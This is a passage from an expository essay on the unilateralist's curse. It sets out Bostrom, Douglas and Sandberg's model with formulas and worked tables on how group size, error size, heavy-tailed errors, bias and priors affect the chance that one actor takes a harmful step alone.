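# The unilateralist's curse: the formal model and what makes the problem worse or milder

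## The situation the model describes

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in group decision-making. It arises when several people, companies or governments can each take a step alone that affects everybody, and each judges separately whether it would do good or harm. Even if they all want what is best for everybody, harmful steps happen too often, because only one of them has to overestimate the benefits for the step to be taken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem and described it with a simple mathematical model that draws on auction theory.

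The first example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. They must decide whether to publish the discovery, which could help others prepare defences but could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

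The dissenter gets his way because the discovery stays secret only if every member of the group keeps quiet. Suppose nine out of ten scientists oppose publication. They would win a vote, but without one they can only keep quiet themselves, which doesn't stop the tenth from publishing. So the member who thinks best of publishing decides for the whole group. He need not be reckless, since he may have weighed the same considerations as carefully as his colleagues and come out slightly in favor of publishing.

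*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case close to this one. One team synthesized the genome of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published it. That team's decision settled the matter for everyone, even though other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse.

The idea dates from about 2012, when Armstrong (2012) wrote *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a short mathematical addendum to a paper he cited as in preparation. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) set out the model in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Social Epistemology* published the final article in January 2016.

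### What the model assumes

An *actor* is anyone who can carry out the *initiative* (here, publication) alone, whatever the others think. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem still arises, in a milder form, when others can undo the initiative, because undoing it takes effort and the harm may come before anyone notices.

Many decisions look unilateral but fail this test. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes a researcher whose computer screening turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Passing the molecule on settles very little, because many later stages of drug development exist to catch side effects. Armstrong accepts the argument about the curse, but thinks it matters mostly where society has built no such safeguards: rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. The HIV leak is such a case, because nobody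 can take the details back after the conference.

The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts, or how many do. The details of the virus are as dangerous in a junior researcher's talk as in the director's, and a second leak adds nothing to the first. A single number, the initiative's *true value*, V*, is therefore enough to describe it. V* is positive if the initiative does good on balance and negative if it does harm, and no actor knows it. The assumption that it doesn't matter who acts, or how many do, is close to exact for the release of information but weaker for projects that take skill. The essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the actors most prone to misjudge an initiative will start bad ones most often and may also carry them out worst, which would make the real harm larger than the harm in the model.

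All the actors want the same thing, the common good. Bostrom and colleagues leave this notion fairly open. Everyone's wellbeing counts towards it, and they allow that the distribution of wellbeing, or things that have value in themselves, might count too. This condition excludes selfish motives. A scientist who leaks for fame may also harm everyone else, but the conflict between his interests and theirs explains that without a theory of group error. In the model, the dissenter leaks because he sincerely thinks it is for the best.

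Real cases often combine honest misjudgment with other motives. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England. He wanted something to hunt, and he reportedly said that they could do little harm, which was an honest misjudgment of the kind the model describes. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

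Because the actors are not selfish, they can disagree only through errors of judgment. Each forms an *estimate*, which equals the true value plus an error. In the basic model the errors are independent, so one scientist's mistake has no bearing on another's. The errors also average out to zero, so no individual leans towards optimism, but the group still leans towards action.

The model also assumes that each actor follows the *naive rule* of acting if and only if their own estimate is positive. The abstract of the 2016 article includes this assumption in the words "if each agent acts on her own personal judgment". The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* uses the HIV case to show why the assumption matters. A scientist's decision to publish changes the outcome only if all the others stay silent. If the others follow the naive rule, their silence means that every one of them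 judged publication harmful. A scientist who realises this has a reason to distrust his own favourable estimate, even if he has never heard his colleagues' views. The curse occurs in its full form only when actors do not reason this way.

Armstrong noted that the reverse problem arises when any one member of a group can block an initiative. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome, and good initiatives fail too often.

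### The winner's curse

The model grew out of an observation about the oil industry. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why firms that had bought drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico were earning so little from them. According to AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved*, the phrase "winner's curse" first appeared in their paper.

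Thaler (1988) retells the explanation in *The Winner's Curse*. Several firms bid for the same tract, and the oil under it is worth the same to all of them. Each firm asks its experts to estimate that value. The estimates are right on average, but they vary widely because nobody can see how much oil there is. (Capen, Clapp and Campbell reported that the highest bid from a serious competitor was commonly five to ten times the lowest.) Firms with high estimates tend to bid high, so the winner is likely to be a firm whose experts overestimated the tract's value, and it may well pay more than the tract is worth.

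This can happen only if the object has a common value, meaning that it is worth much the same to every bidder. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) contrasts a raw diamond, which dealers want only for what the cut stones will fetch, with a charity dinner with a celebrity. Each bidder's value for the dinner is independent of the others', so outbidding them doesn't suggest a mistake. But a dealer who wins the diamond learns that every other dealer thought it was worth less. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 economics prize, showed that bidders who understand this will bid below their own best estimate of the object's value.

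The effect occurs even with few bidders. If each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest of five is too high 97% of the time, as the textbook section *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* shows. The highest is too low only when all five are, and the chance of that is (1/2)^5, or about 3%.

The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, with scientists in place of bidders and the decision to publish in place of the winning bid. Unlike a bidder, who seeks her own gain, an actor in the model seeks the common good. As a result, a scientist who overestimates the value of publishing hurts everyone, including the colleagues who judged correctly, whereas an oil company that overestimates the value of a tract mainly hurts itself.

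The unilateralist's curse also differs from the winner's curse in which errors count. Thaler calls auction winners cursed if they lose money or if they profit less than they expected. But an actor who overrates a good initiative does no damage, since it should go ahead anyway. Harm occurs only when the initiative's true value is below zero and someone's error is large enough to lift their estimate above zero. The probability that one of five scientists will leak a dangerous discovery therefore depends partly on how dangerous the discovery is and how large their errors tend to be. The 97% figure for auctions doesn't measure that probability.

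### Errors in numbers

An invented example with five scientists is enough to introduce the statistical terms. Let the true value of publication be −1, in arbitrary units.

| Scientist | Error | Estimate | Under the naive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.3 | −1.3 | stays silent |
| B | +0.6 | −0.4 | stays silent |
| C | −1.1 | −2.1 | stays silent |
| D | +1.4 | +0.4 | publishes |
| E | −0.6 | −1.6 | stays silent |

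The five errors add up to zero, so the average estimate is exactly right. Publication goes ahead all the same.

The *standard deviation* measures the typical size of an error. It is the square root of the average squared error, which is about 0.9 for these five errors. The model's *noise*, σ, is the standard deviation an actor's errors would have over a very long run of judgments. In this example, σ is 1.

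The model usually draws errors from a *normal distribution*, or bell curve. Small errors are common, large ones are rare, and errors in either direction are equally likely. About 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two. Scientist D's error is not unusual by this standard. The highest of five independent estimates is too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average, according to the table in *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*.

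The *cumulative distribution function*, F(d), gives the probability that an error is d or less. For a normal distribution with σ = 1, F(0) is 0.50, F(1) is 0.84 and F(2) is 0.98. When the true value is −1, a scientist wrongly favours publication only if her error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 1 − F(1), or about 16%. The *chance of action*, P, is the probability that at least one member of the group goes ahead. For five independent scientists, P is much higher than 16%.

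The errors may not be independent, though, because the scientists may have read the same papers or trained under the same professor. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how closely their errors move together. At ρ = 0, knowing that D's error is +1.4 doesn't help us predict anyone else's. At ρ = 1, all five make the same error, so they are no more likely to leak than one scientist would be. If the error is +1.4 they all want to publish, and if it is −0.3 none of them does.

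The last term is the *prior*, the distribution of true values among the initiatives that actors might face. It affects what D should conclude from his estimate of +0.4. Suppose the true values of discoveries like this one are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The error in D's estimate has the same standard deviation, so his best guess is halfway between the prior mean and his estimate, at −0.3. He should keep quiet, even if he is the only person who could publish. If the prior mean is 0 instead, his best guess is +0.2, and he should publish if he is the only person who could.

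### Two meanings of severity

How bad the curse is can mean how likely a harmful initiative is to happen, or how much the group loses on average. The chance of action answers the first question. The second needs the *expected loss*, which is the chance of action on a harmful initiative multiplied by the harm it does. The two measures can rank the same cases quite differently, even with a single actor. These figures follow from the normal distribution with σ = 1:

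| True value | Chance that one actor goes ahead | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The barely harmful initiative goes ahead almost half the time but does little damage. The worst one would do thirty times as much damage, but the actor almost never takes it, because only an error of more than three standard deviations would make it look good. The middle one has the largest expected loss of the three, because it is harmful enough to matter and its value is close enough to zero that an ordinary error can make it look good.

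That ranking depends on there being only one actor and on very large errors being as rare as they are in a normal distribution. With many actors, or with more frequent extreme errors, the worst initiative becomes much less safe to ignore. Calculating the average loss over many decisions also requires knowing how often each kind of initiative comes up, which is given by the prior.

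## How the chance of action grows with the number of actors

When a discovery has a true value of −1 and the noise is 1, each scientist has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring publication. The chance that somebody in the group publishes follows from this figure, because the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied together.

### The formula

Take any harmful initiative, so that V* is below zero. An actor's estimate is V* + d, where d is her error, so it comes out positive only if d is greater than −V*, the size of the harm. F(−V*) is the probability that an error is no larger than that. The probability p that one actor wrongly goes ahead is therefore

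p = 1 − F(−V*).

She refrains with probability 1 − p. Nothing happens only if all N actors refrain, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times:

(1 − p)^N = F(−V*)^N.

In every other case at least one actor goes ahead, so the chance of action is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

This is Bostrom and colleagues' central formula. With V* = −1 and σ = 1, F(−V*) is 0.841. The probability that five scientists all keep quiet is 0.841^5, or 42%, so the probability that the discovery becomes public is 58%. The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes, and for initiatives two and three times as harmful.

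| Actors | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that for V* = −1 the chance of action passes 50% at four actors. The formula gives 49.9% for four, so passing 50% takes five, though the difference is unimportant.

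For V* = −1, the second actor raises the chance of action by 13 percentage points and the twentieth by only 0.6. An extra actor changes the outcome only if all the others have refrained, and in a group of nineteen somebody almost always goes ahead. For V* = −3, mistakes are so rare that two actors hardly ever both make one, so the chance of action is close to N times p. The initiative is almost exactly ten times as likely to go ahead with ten actors as with one.

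### How many actors it takes

In a note to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. As N grows, P rises steadily towards 1, unless F(−V*) equals 1. This follows because P is 1 minus the Nth power of F(−V*). If F(−V*) is less than 1, that power approaches zero as N grows. If F(−V*) equals 1, the power is always 1, so P is zero for any number of actors.

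Adding actors does not raise the chance of action if errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit. For example, if nobody overrates an initiative by more than two units, one with a true value of −3 looks bad to everybody, so nobody acts, however many actors there are. This exception does not apply to normally distributed errors, which have no upper limit.

The theorem doesn't require errors to average zero. According to another note in the working paper, the chance of action still grows with N when actors lean towards pessimism, as long as some actor could make a big enough mistake. Suppose everyone underrates initiatives by one unit on average. An initiative worth −1 then has the same chance of going ahead as one worth −2 would have with unbiased actors. With five actors, this lowers the chance from 57.8% to 10.9%, but with a hundred actors the chance is still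 90%.

A limit says nothing about speed, though, and real groups are finite. Setting P to one half and solving for N gives

N = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 0.69 / p,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the approximation improves as p gets smaller. The number of actors needed to pass one half is 5, 31 or 514 when the initiative lies one, two or three standard deviations below zero. At four standard deviations it is about 22,000. Twenty governments are nowhere near enough to make an initiative that bad likely, but the number of people who could post a dangerous file online might be.

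N counts everyone who is able to act, which can include people nobody had thought of. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that secrecy was feeding the Cold War, and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues, who give this example, think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. Anyone who estimated the chance of a leak using N = 4 would have set it too low.

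### The highest of N estimates

The initiative goes ahead exactly when the highest estimate in the group is above zero, so the same result also follows from how far the highest of N estimates tends to lie above the true value.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through the mathematics of the highest estimate for a single decision-maker who picks the option that looks best among several and is disappointed on average. The same mathematics applies to the unilateralist's curse, where many judges estimate the value of one option. The highest of N errors is below a given level only if all N errors are below it, so its cumulative distribution function is F^N. At −V*, this equals F(−V*)^N, the probability that nobody acts.

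Smith and Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse, tabulated how far the highest estimate exceeds the truth on average. The excess is zero for a single estimate, 0.56σ for two, 1.03σ for four, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten. For larger groups, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula that approximates the excess as 1.87σ for twenty estimates, 3.2σ for a thousand and 4.9σ for a million.

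The average highest error grows very slowly as actors are added. Going from five actors to twenty raises it by only 0.7σ, but for V* = −1 this increases the chance of action from 58% to 97%. Someone acts whenever the highest error exceeds a fixed threshold, here +1. The highest error often falls below that threshold with five actors, but rarely does with twenty.

The slow growth also explains why very harmful initiatives need so many actors before they are likely to go ahead. The highest error averages about 1σ with four actors, 2σ with thirty and 3σ with five hundred. These are roughly the numbers of actors at which the chance of action passes one half for V* = −1, −2 and −3. The match is only approximate because the average highest error is slightly above the median. With five actors the median is 1.13σ, so an initiative with a true value of −1.13 has an even chance of going ahead.

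### Why a vote gets better as the group grows

Part of large groups' reputation for good judgment rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the obverse of that theorem. The theorem concerns majority votes, although they describe it as a result about the group's average estimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the voters choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

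The scientists in the example meet these conditions. Each has an 84% chance of judging correctly that publication would be harmful. If five of them vote, a majority wrongly favours publication only 3.1% of the time, and with twenty-one voters that falls to about 0.01%. If any one of them can publish alone, the chance of publication is 57.8% with five scientists and 97.3% with twenty-one. The difference is due to the decision rule, since the scientists and their errors are the same in both cases.

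The average estimate does even better than a vote. Averaging N independent errors divides their standard deviation by the square root of N, so the average of five estimates has a standard deviation of 0.45. This average is above zero only if it is more than two standard deviations too high, which happens about 1.3% of the time.

The proof that large majorities are right uses the law of large numbers, by which the share of correct votes in a big group settles close to each voter's probability of being right. The same law makes a mistaken action likely when any member can act alone. If each of a hundred scientists has an 84% chance of correctly judging that publication is a bad idea, about sixteen will favor it. They would lose a binding vote by about 84 to 16, but without one, any of them could publish.

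For the same reason, competence protects much less than it does in a vote. Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right even if each voter does only slightly better than a coin toss. When each actor can act alone, any fixed chance of error, however small, makes a mistaken action almost certain with enough actors. Both results assume that errors are independent.

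### Yes-or-no judgments

The numerical scale isn't essential. If each actor simply judges an initiative good or bad, and judges a harmful one correctly with probability q, then everyone refrains with probability q^N and

P = 1 − q^N.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies this version to a hypothetical case of ten organisations that want to prevent the mistreatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration. Each must decide whether to turn the subject into a national political issue now, when waiting would be better. Each has a 90% chance of correctly deciding to wait. In the example, nine wait and the tenth goes ahead. This is not unusual, since ten actors with a 10% error rate make one mistake on average. The chance that at least one organisation errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

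The essay then supposes that critics inside and outside each organisation attack its reasoning before it acts, and that this cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%. The chance of action drops to 26%. But if the field grows to thirty-five organisations, each 97% reliable, the chance returns to about 65%.

In both cases, the number of actors is close to 1/p, so about one mistake is expected. Whenever this holds, the chance that someone acts is a little under two thirds. Comparing the number of actors with 1/p is therefore a quick way to check a real group. For example, if each actor has a one in fifty chance of misjudging an initiative badly enough to go ahead, a group of five can probably be relied on not to act, but a group of fifty probably can't.

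An actor's reliability depends on how bad the initiative is, so a single figure can't cover every case. In the version with estimates, q equals F(−V*), so an actor who is 90% reliable on an initiative 1.28 standard deviations below zero is 99.9% reliable on one three standard deviations below. The essay's figure is for "tricky cases" and does not apply to an obvious disaster.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives another example, with fifteen actors who are each right 75% of the time. Under the naive rule, a harmful paper would be published with probability 98.7%, while a majority vote would approve it only 1.7% of the time. If actors instead take account of what the others' silence implies, the post's formula puts the chance of publishing a harmful paper at about 42% as the group grows very large. This assumes that good and bad papers are equally likely beforehand and that the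 two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

### Good initiatives and shared approval

The formula for P also holds when V* is positive, but then action is the right outcome. The group misses a good initiative only if every member underrates it enough to refrain, which has probability F(−V*)^N. For a true value of +1, a single actor misses the initiative 15.9% of the time, while a group of five misses it about 0.01% of the time.

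Among five actors, the chance that at least one gets the sign wrong is 57.8% whether the true value is −1 or +1. One such mistake is enough for a harmful initiative to go ahead, but it doesn't stop a good one, because another actor can still undertake it. Bostrom and colleagues point out this asymmetry in the working paper.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the same arithmetic in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, long before the curse had a name. They compared two ways for a pair of fallible managers to choose projects. In a polyarchy, either manager can accept a project, and the second reviews anything the first rejects. In a hierarchy, both must approve. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. If each manager is as reliable as the scientists (84%), the polyarchy accepts 97% of good projects and 29% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 71% and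 2.5%. Sah and Stiglitz also noted that as a polyarchy gains members, the probability that it accepts any given project, good or bad, approaches one.

Some initiatives need more than one supporter but less than a majority. The essay on digital minds describes a political movement that no single advocate could start but any two could. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general formula for a group of any size that needs any fixed number of approvals. For an initiative worth −1 that needs two supporters, the chance of action is 18% with five actors, 49% with ten and 85% with twenty. Requiring a second supporter means that it takes a larger group to reach the same chance of action, but the chance still rises as the group grows if the requirement stays at two. A majority rule avoids this because the number of approvals needed grows with the group.

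In another arrangement in the 1985 paper, any one of several units can accept a project, but each unit needs several internal approvals. Suppose five laboratories can each publish a discovery, and each requires two scientists to approve it independently. Requiring the second approval lowers the chance that a discovery worth −1 gets out from 57.8% to 12%, while one worth +1 is still published 99.8% of the time. The second approval therefore prevents most harmful releases and blocks very few good ones, provided that the second scientist forms her own judgment. The risk would still rise with more laboratories, though from a much lower starting point.

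### Repeated decisions

So far each actor has judged one initiative once. A group may instead face many different initiatives, or consider the same one repeatedly.

News organisations face many such decisions. Bostrom and colleagues mention the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged, a celebrity's suicide and leaked government documents. In each case publication may do harm. If five outlets each hold the same ten stories, all with a true value of −1, about six of the stories will come out on average. If only one outlet held them, between one and two would come out on average. The chance that five outlets keep all ten quiet is about 0.02%.

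Coming back to the same initiative has a less obvious effect. Under the naive rule, a decision to go ahead is final, while a decision to refrain lasts only until somebody thinks about it again. If each of N actors considers the question m times, and each fresh look brings a fresh, independent error, then

P = 1 − F(−V*)^(N × m).

Five scientists who each consider a discovery once a year for four years have twenty chances to err. If the discovery is worth −1, the probability that one of them releases it is 96.8%, the same as for twenty scientists who each consider it once. Even a scientist who alone knows of the discovery has a 57.8% chance of releasing it if she evaluates it afresh five times.

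The physicist Joseph Rotblat changed his mind in this way. In 1939 he noticed that the fission of uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start, and realised that this could make an enormously powerful bomb possible. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom and colleagues set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat. The war had changed what was at stake, so his second judgement was not simply another draw from the same distribution of errors. Still, his vow of silence did not prevent him or anyone else from sharing the idea later, and once he had shared it he could not take it back.

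Repetition matters more when each look is more independent of the earlier ones. Someone who reviews the same evidence with the same assumptions will mostly repeat her original error, so ten looks are little more dangerous than one. New evidence can make later estimates more accurate, which lowers the chance of a mistake at each look. The formula with N × m describes the worst of these cases. It fits best where actors rely on a passing impression, or where staff turnover means a different person looks at the question each time.

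An actor can also protect herself by remembering her earlier estimates. Suppose an initiative is worth −1 and she acts only if the average of all her estimates so far is positive. By the fourth estimate, that average has half the noise of a single estimate, and the chance that it is above zero is 2.3% instead of 15.9%. Over an unlimited number of estimates, the chance that she ever acts is about 20%, whereas it would approach 100% if she used only her latest estimate each time.

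Some initiatives are harmful now but would be good later, so actors must repeatedly decide whether the time has come. The organisations in the digital minds essay face this decision, since waiting for the science to develop would probably lead to better policy. The organisation with the earliest date in mind sets the date for all of them. If each organisation's estimate of the right date is unbiased but has a standard deviation of two years, the earliest of five estimates will be 2.3 years too early on average, and the earliest of twenty will be 3.7 years too early. For such cases, the essay recommends aiming for a later date than the one you think best.

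## How the size and shape of the errors matter

A harmful initiative goes ahead when somebody's error is larger than the harm. The likelihood of this depends on the usual size of the errors and on how often an unusually large one occurs.

### Harm relative to noise

With normal errors, an actor's error d is σ times z, where z is a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under the naive rule she wrongly goes ahead if σz is greater than |V*|, the size of the harm. This is the same as z being greater than |V*|/σ, so

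p = 1 − Φ(|V*|/σ) and P = 1 − Φ(|V*|/σ)^N,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of z. Harm and noise enter the formula only as a ratio. An initiative worth −2 that actors judge with a noise of 2 is exactly as likely to go ahead as one worth −1 that they judge with a noise of 1, although it does twice the damage. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether the actors count in lives or in dollars.

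For an initiative worth −1, the formula gives these chances of action:

| Noise (σ) | One actor | Five actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 57.8% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| no limit | 50% | 96.9% |

The last row gives the upper limit on the chance that anyone acts. As noise grows, the true value has less influence on each actor's estimate, and each decision approaches a coin toss. All N actors would then refrain with probability 2^(−N), so the limit is 1 − 2^(−N).

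Below that ceiling, greater accuracy helps a great deal. If actors halve their noise from 1 to 0.5, an initiative worth −1 is about as likely to go ahead with 37 actors as it was with five. Halving the noise again raises that number to more than 27,000. Where it's hard to limit who can act, better evidence may be the more practical protection, provided it reaches everyone who might act.

### How often very large errors occur

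The standard deviation doesn't settle how often an error of five standard deviations occurs. For normal errors the answer is about once in 3.5 million judgments. A *Student's t-distribution* is also a symmetrical bell curve, but with more weight in its tails, the regions far from the centre. A parameter called the degrees of freedom sets how much more: the fewer the degrees of freedom, the heavier the tails. With three degrees of freedom, and the curve rescaled to have standard deviation σ, one actor's chance of wrongly acting has an exact formula. Writing k for |V*|/σ,

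p = (1/π) × [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)].

At k = 5 this is 0.16%, or about one judgment in 600.

The table compares three error distributions with the same standard deviation, for twenty actors. In the uniform distribution, every error between −1.73σ and +1.73σ is equally likely and larger ones never happen.

| Harm, in standard deviations | Uniform errors | Normal errors | Student's t, three degrees of freedom |
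| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.1% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 36.9% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 0 | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0006% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0 | practically 0 | 0.4% |

For an initiative five standard deviations below zero, heavy-tailed errors make action more than five thousand times as likely as normal errors do. For mildly harmful initiatives, heavy tails make action somewhat less likely. This is because the two distributions have the same standard deviation, so the one with more very large errors must also have more small ones. The two kinds of error make action equally likely at about 2.1 standard deviations below zero.

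So heavy tails mostly change the risk from the worst initiatives, which look almost safe under normal errors. With normal errors, the chance of action passes one half at 514 actors for an initiative three standard deviations below zero, about 22,000 for four and 2.4 million for five. With the heavy-tailed errors, it does so at about 100, 225 and 428 actors.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, explains why the two sequences differ so much. As *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) explains, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample has only three possible shapes. The upper tail of the individual draws determines which one applies.

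If errors have an upper limit, the largest of N errors approaches that limit as N grows but cannot exceed it. This is the Weibull class. An actor's errors might have such a limit if some fact restricts how large she can believe the benefits are. For example, someone who knows how many people a disease kills cannot believe that publishing a discovery about it will save more than that.

Normal errors belong to the Gumbel class, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) defines by tails that have no upper limit but shrink faster than any power of the error's size. According to *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (2026), the largest of N normal errors with standard deviation σ is typically about σ√(2 ln N). This grows so slowly with N that, for the largest error to match the harm, the number of actors must rise by a larger factor with each additional standard deviation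 of harm.

The t-distribution belongs to the Fréchet class, whose tails shrink only as a power of the error's size. With three degrees of freedom, the chance of an error beyond k falls roughly as 1/k³, so the largest of N errors grows as the cube root of N. With eight times as many actors, the largest error is about twice as big. It is typically around 6σ among a thousand actors and 60σ among a million. An error of 60σ would lead an actor to go ahead with almost any initiative, however bad.

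The best evidence on which of these describes real judgments comes from scientific measurement. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by its reported uncertainty. If errors were normal and the reported uncertainties correct, about six pairs in ten million would disagree by more than five standard deviations. The actual share was 2% in medicine, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 12% in the laboratory comparisons. Student's t-distributions with roughly two to three degrees of freedom fitted the differences far better than a normal curve.

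Some of the large errors had mundane causes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units instead of about 31. Other errors had subtler causes. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the fault to a plausible but wrong assumption about one piece of equipment. Care and experience helped only in some fields. Errors at six leading national laboratories had much lighter tails (about ten degrees of freedom) when the laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, but not when they did chemical analyses such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

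Bailey's figures don't transfer directly to the model. Part of the excess comes from researchers who understated their uncertainty, so a "five standard deviation" disagreement may be less extreme than it sounds. A t-distribution with two or fewer degrees of freedom has no finite standard deviation, so σ is no longer a usable measure of noise. Bailey also looked only at measurements, whereas an actor in the model judges an initiative's whole effect on the common good. But such judgments probably don't have lighter tails than the measurements he studied, because they rest on more assumptions and usually have no independent check. For very harmful initiatives, the probabilities in the normal column are therefore probably far too low.

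### One unreliable actor

Actors also differ in how well they judge. If each has their own error distribution, the chance that all of them refrain is the product of their separate chances, so

P = 1 − F₁(−V*) × F₂(−V*) × … × F_N(−V*).

Suppose four scientists have a noise of 0.5 and a fifth has a noise of 3, and the discovery is worth −1. Each of the first four refrains from publishing with probability 97.7%, and the fifth with probability 63.1%. The chance that somebody publishes is 1 − 0.977^4 × 0.631, or 42.5%. If the fifth scientist also had a noise of 0.5, it would be 10.9%.

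Most of the risk comes from the scientist with the noisiest estimates. On his own he would publish 36.9% of the time, while the other four together would do so 8.8% of the time. Making the four careful scientists infallible lowers the group's risk only from 42.5% to 36.9%, whereas reducing his noise from 3 to 1 lowers it to 23.3%. In 87% of the cases where someone publishes, he is among those who favored it.

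The average noise in this group is 1, but a group of five who all have a noise of 1 would publish the discovery worth −1 more often, with probability 57.8%. The uniform group would publish a discovery worth −3 less often, with probability 0.7% compared with 15.9% for the mixed group. Mixing reliable and unreliable actors works like a heavy tail, producing many small errors and a few huge ones. Heavy tails can also arise this way. If each actor's errors are normal but nobody can tell the reliable actors from the unreliable ones, the errors of an actor picked at random have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

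A group's average competence is therefore a poor guide to the risk it poses. A better guide is how bad the worst judge is among those who could act. That person may still be fairly competent when only a few specialists understand a discovery, but is likely to be worse when the danger comes from a file that anyone can copy.

### Optimism and pessimism

Unlike noise, a *bias* is a lean in one direction that doesn't average out. If every actor overrates initiatives by b on average, the error needed to favor a harmful one shrinks by b, and one actor's chance of wrongly acting becomes

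p = 1 − Φ((|V*| − b)/σ).

With a noise of 1 and a bias of +1, an actor judging an initiative worth −1 is as likely to favor it as not. A group of five goes ahead 96.9% of the time. Some of that is due to optimism and some to the number of people who can act, and Bostrom and colleagues keep the two apart. In a note to the working paper they point out that optimism can lead even a lone actor to do something very harmful, and that this has nothing to do with the curse. (An actor who cares more about his own country than about the common good isn't biased in this sense either, though from outside the two can look alike.)

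Random errors and shared biases need different remedies. If five unbiased actors average their estimates, they wrongly favor an initiative worth −1 only 1.3% of the time. If they share a bias of +1, they favor it half the time, and five hundred actors would do no better. Bostrom and colleagues say that a majority vote reduces bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

Pessimism can offset the curse. The highest of five errors has a median of 1.13σ, so if all five actors underrate everything by that amount, an initiative with a true value of zero goes ahead half the time, just as it would with one unbiased actor. Bostrom and colleagues allow for such cases but think they may be rare. Twenty actors would have to underrate everything by 1.82σ to get the same result, so pessimism that offsets the curse in a small group becomes too weak as the group grows.

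Bias also produces a first exception to the rule that more noise means more harm. Suppose a lone actor overrates everything by 1 on average, so her estimates of an initiative worth −0.5 average +0.5. She goes ahead 69% of the time when the noise is 1, but 84% of the time when it is 0.5, because her estimates then fall below zero less often.

### Actors who discount their own estimates

An unbiased actor can also become safer as her estimates get noisier, if she knows how unreliable they are. Under the naive rule, she takes an estimate at face value even when she knows it is little better than a guess. A more sensible actor combines the estimate with her prior.

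Let the prior be normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and let x be her estimate. Her best guess about the true value is then an average of the two, weighted by how informative each is:

best guess = (τ²x + σ²m) / (τ² + σ²).

The noisier her estimate, the more weight goes to the prior. She acts if the best guess is positive, which requires

x > −mσ²/τ².

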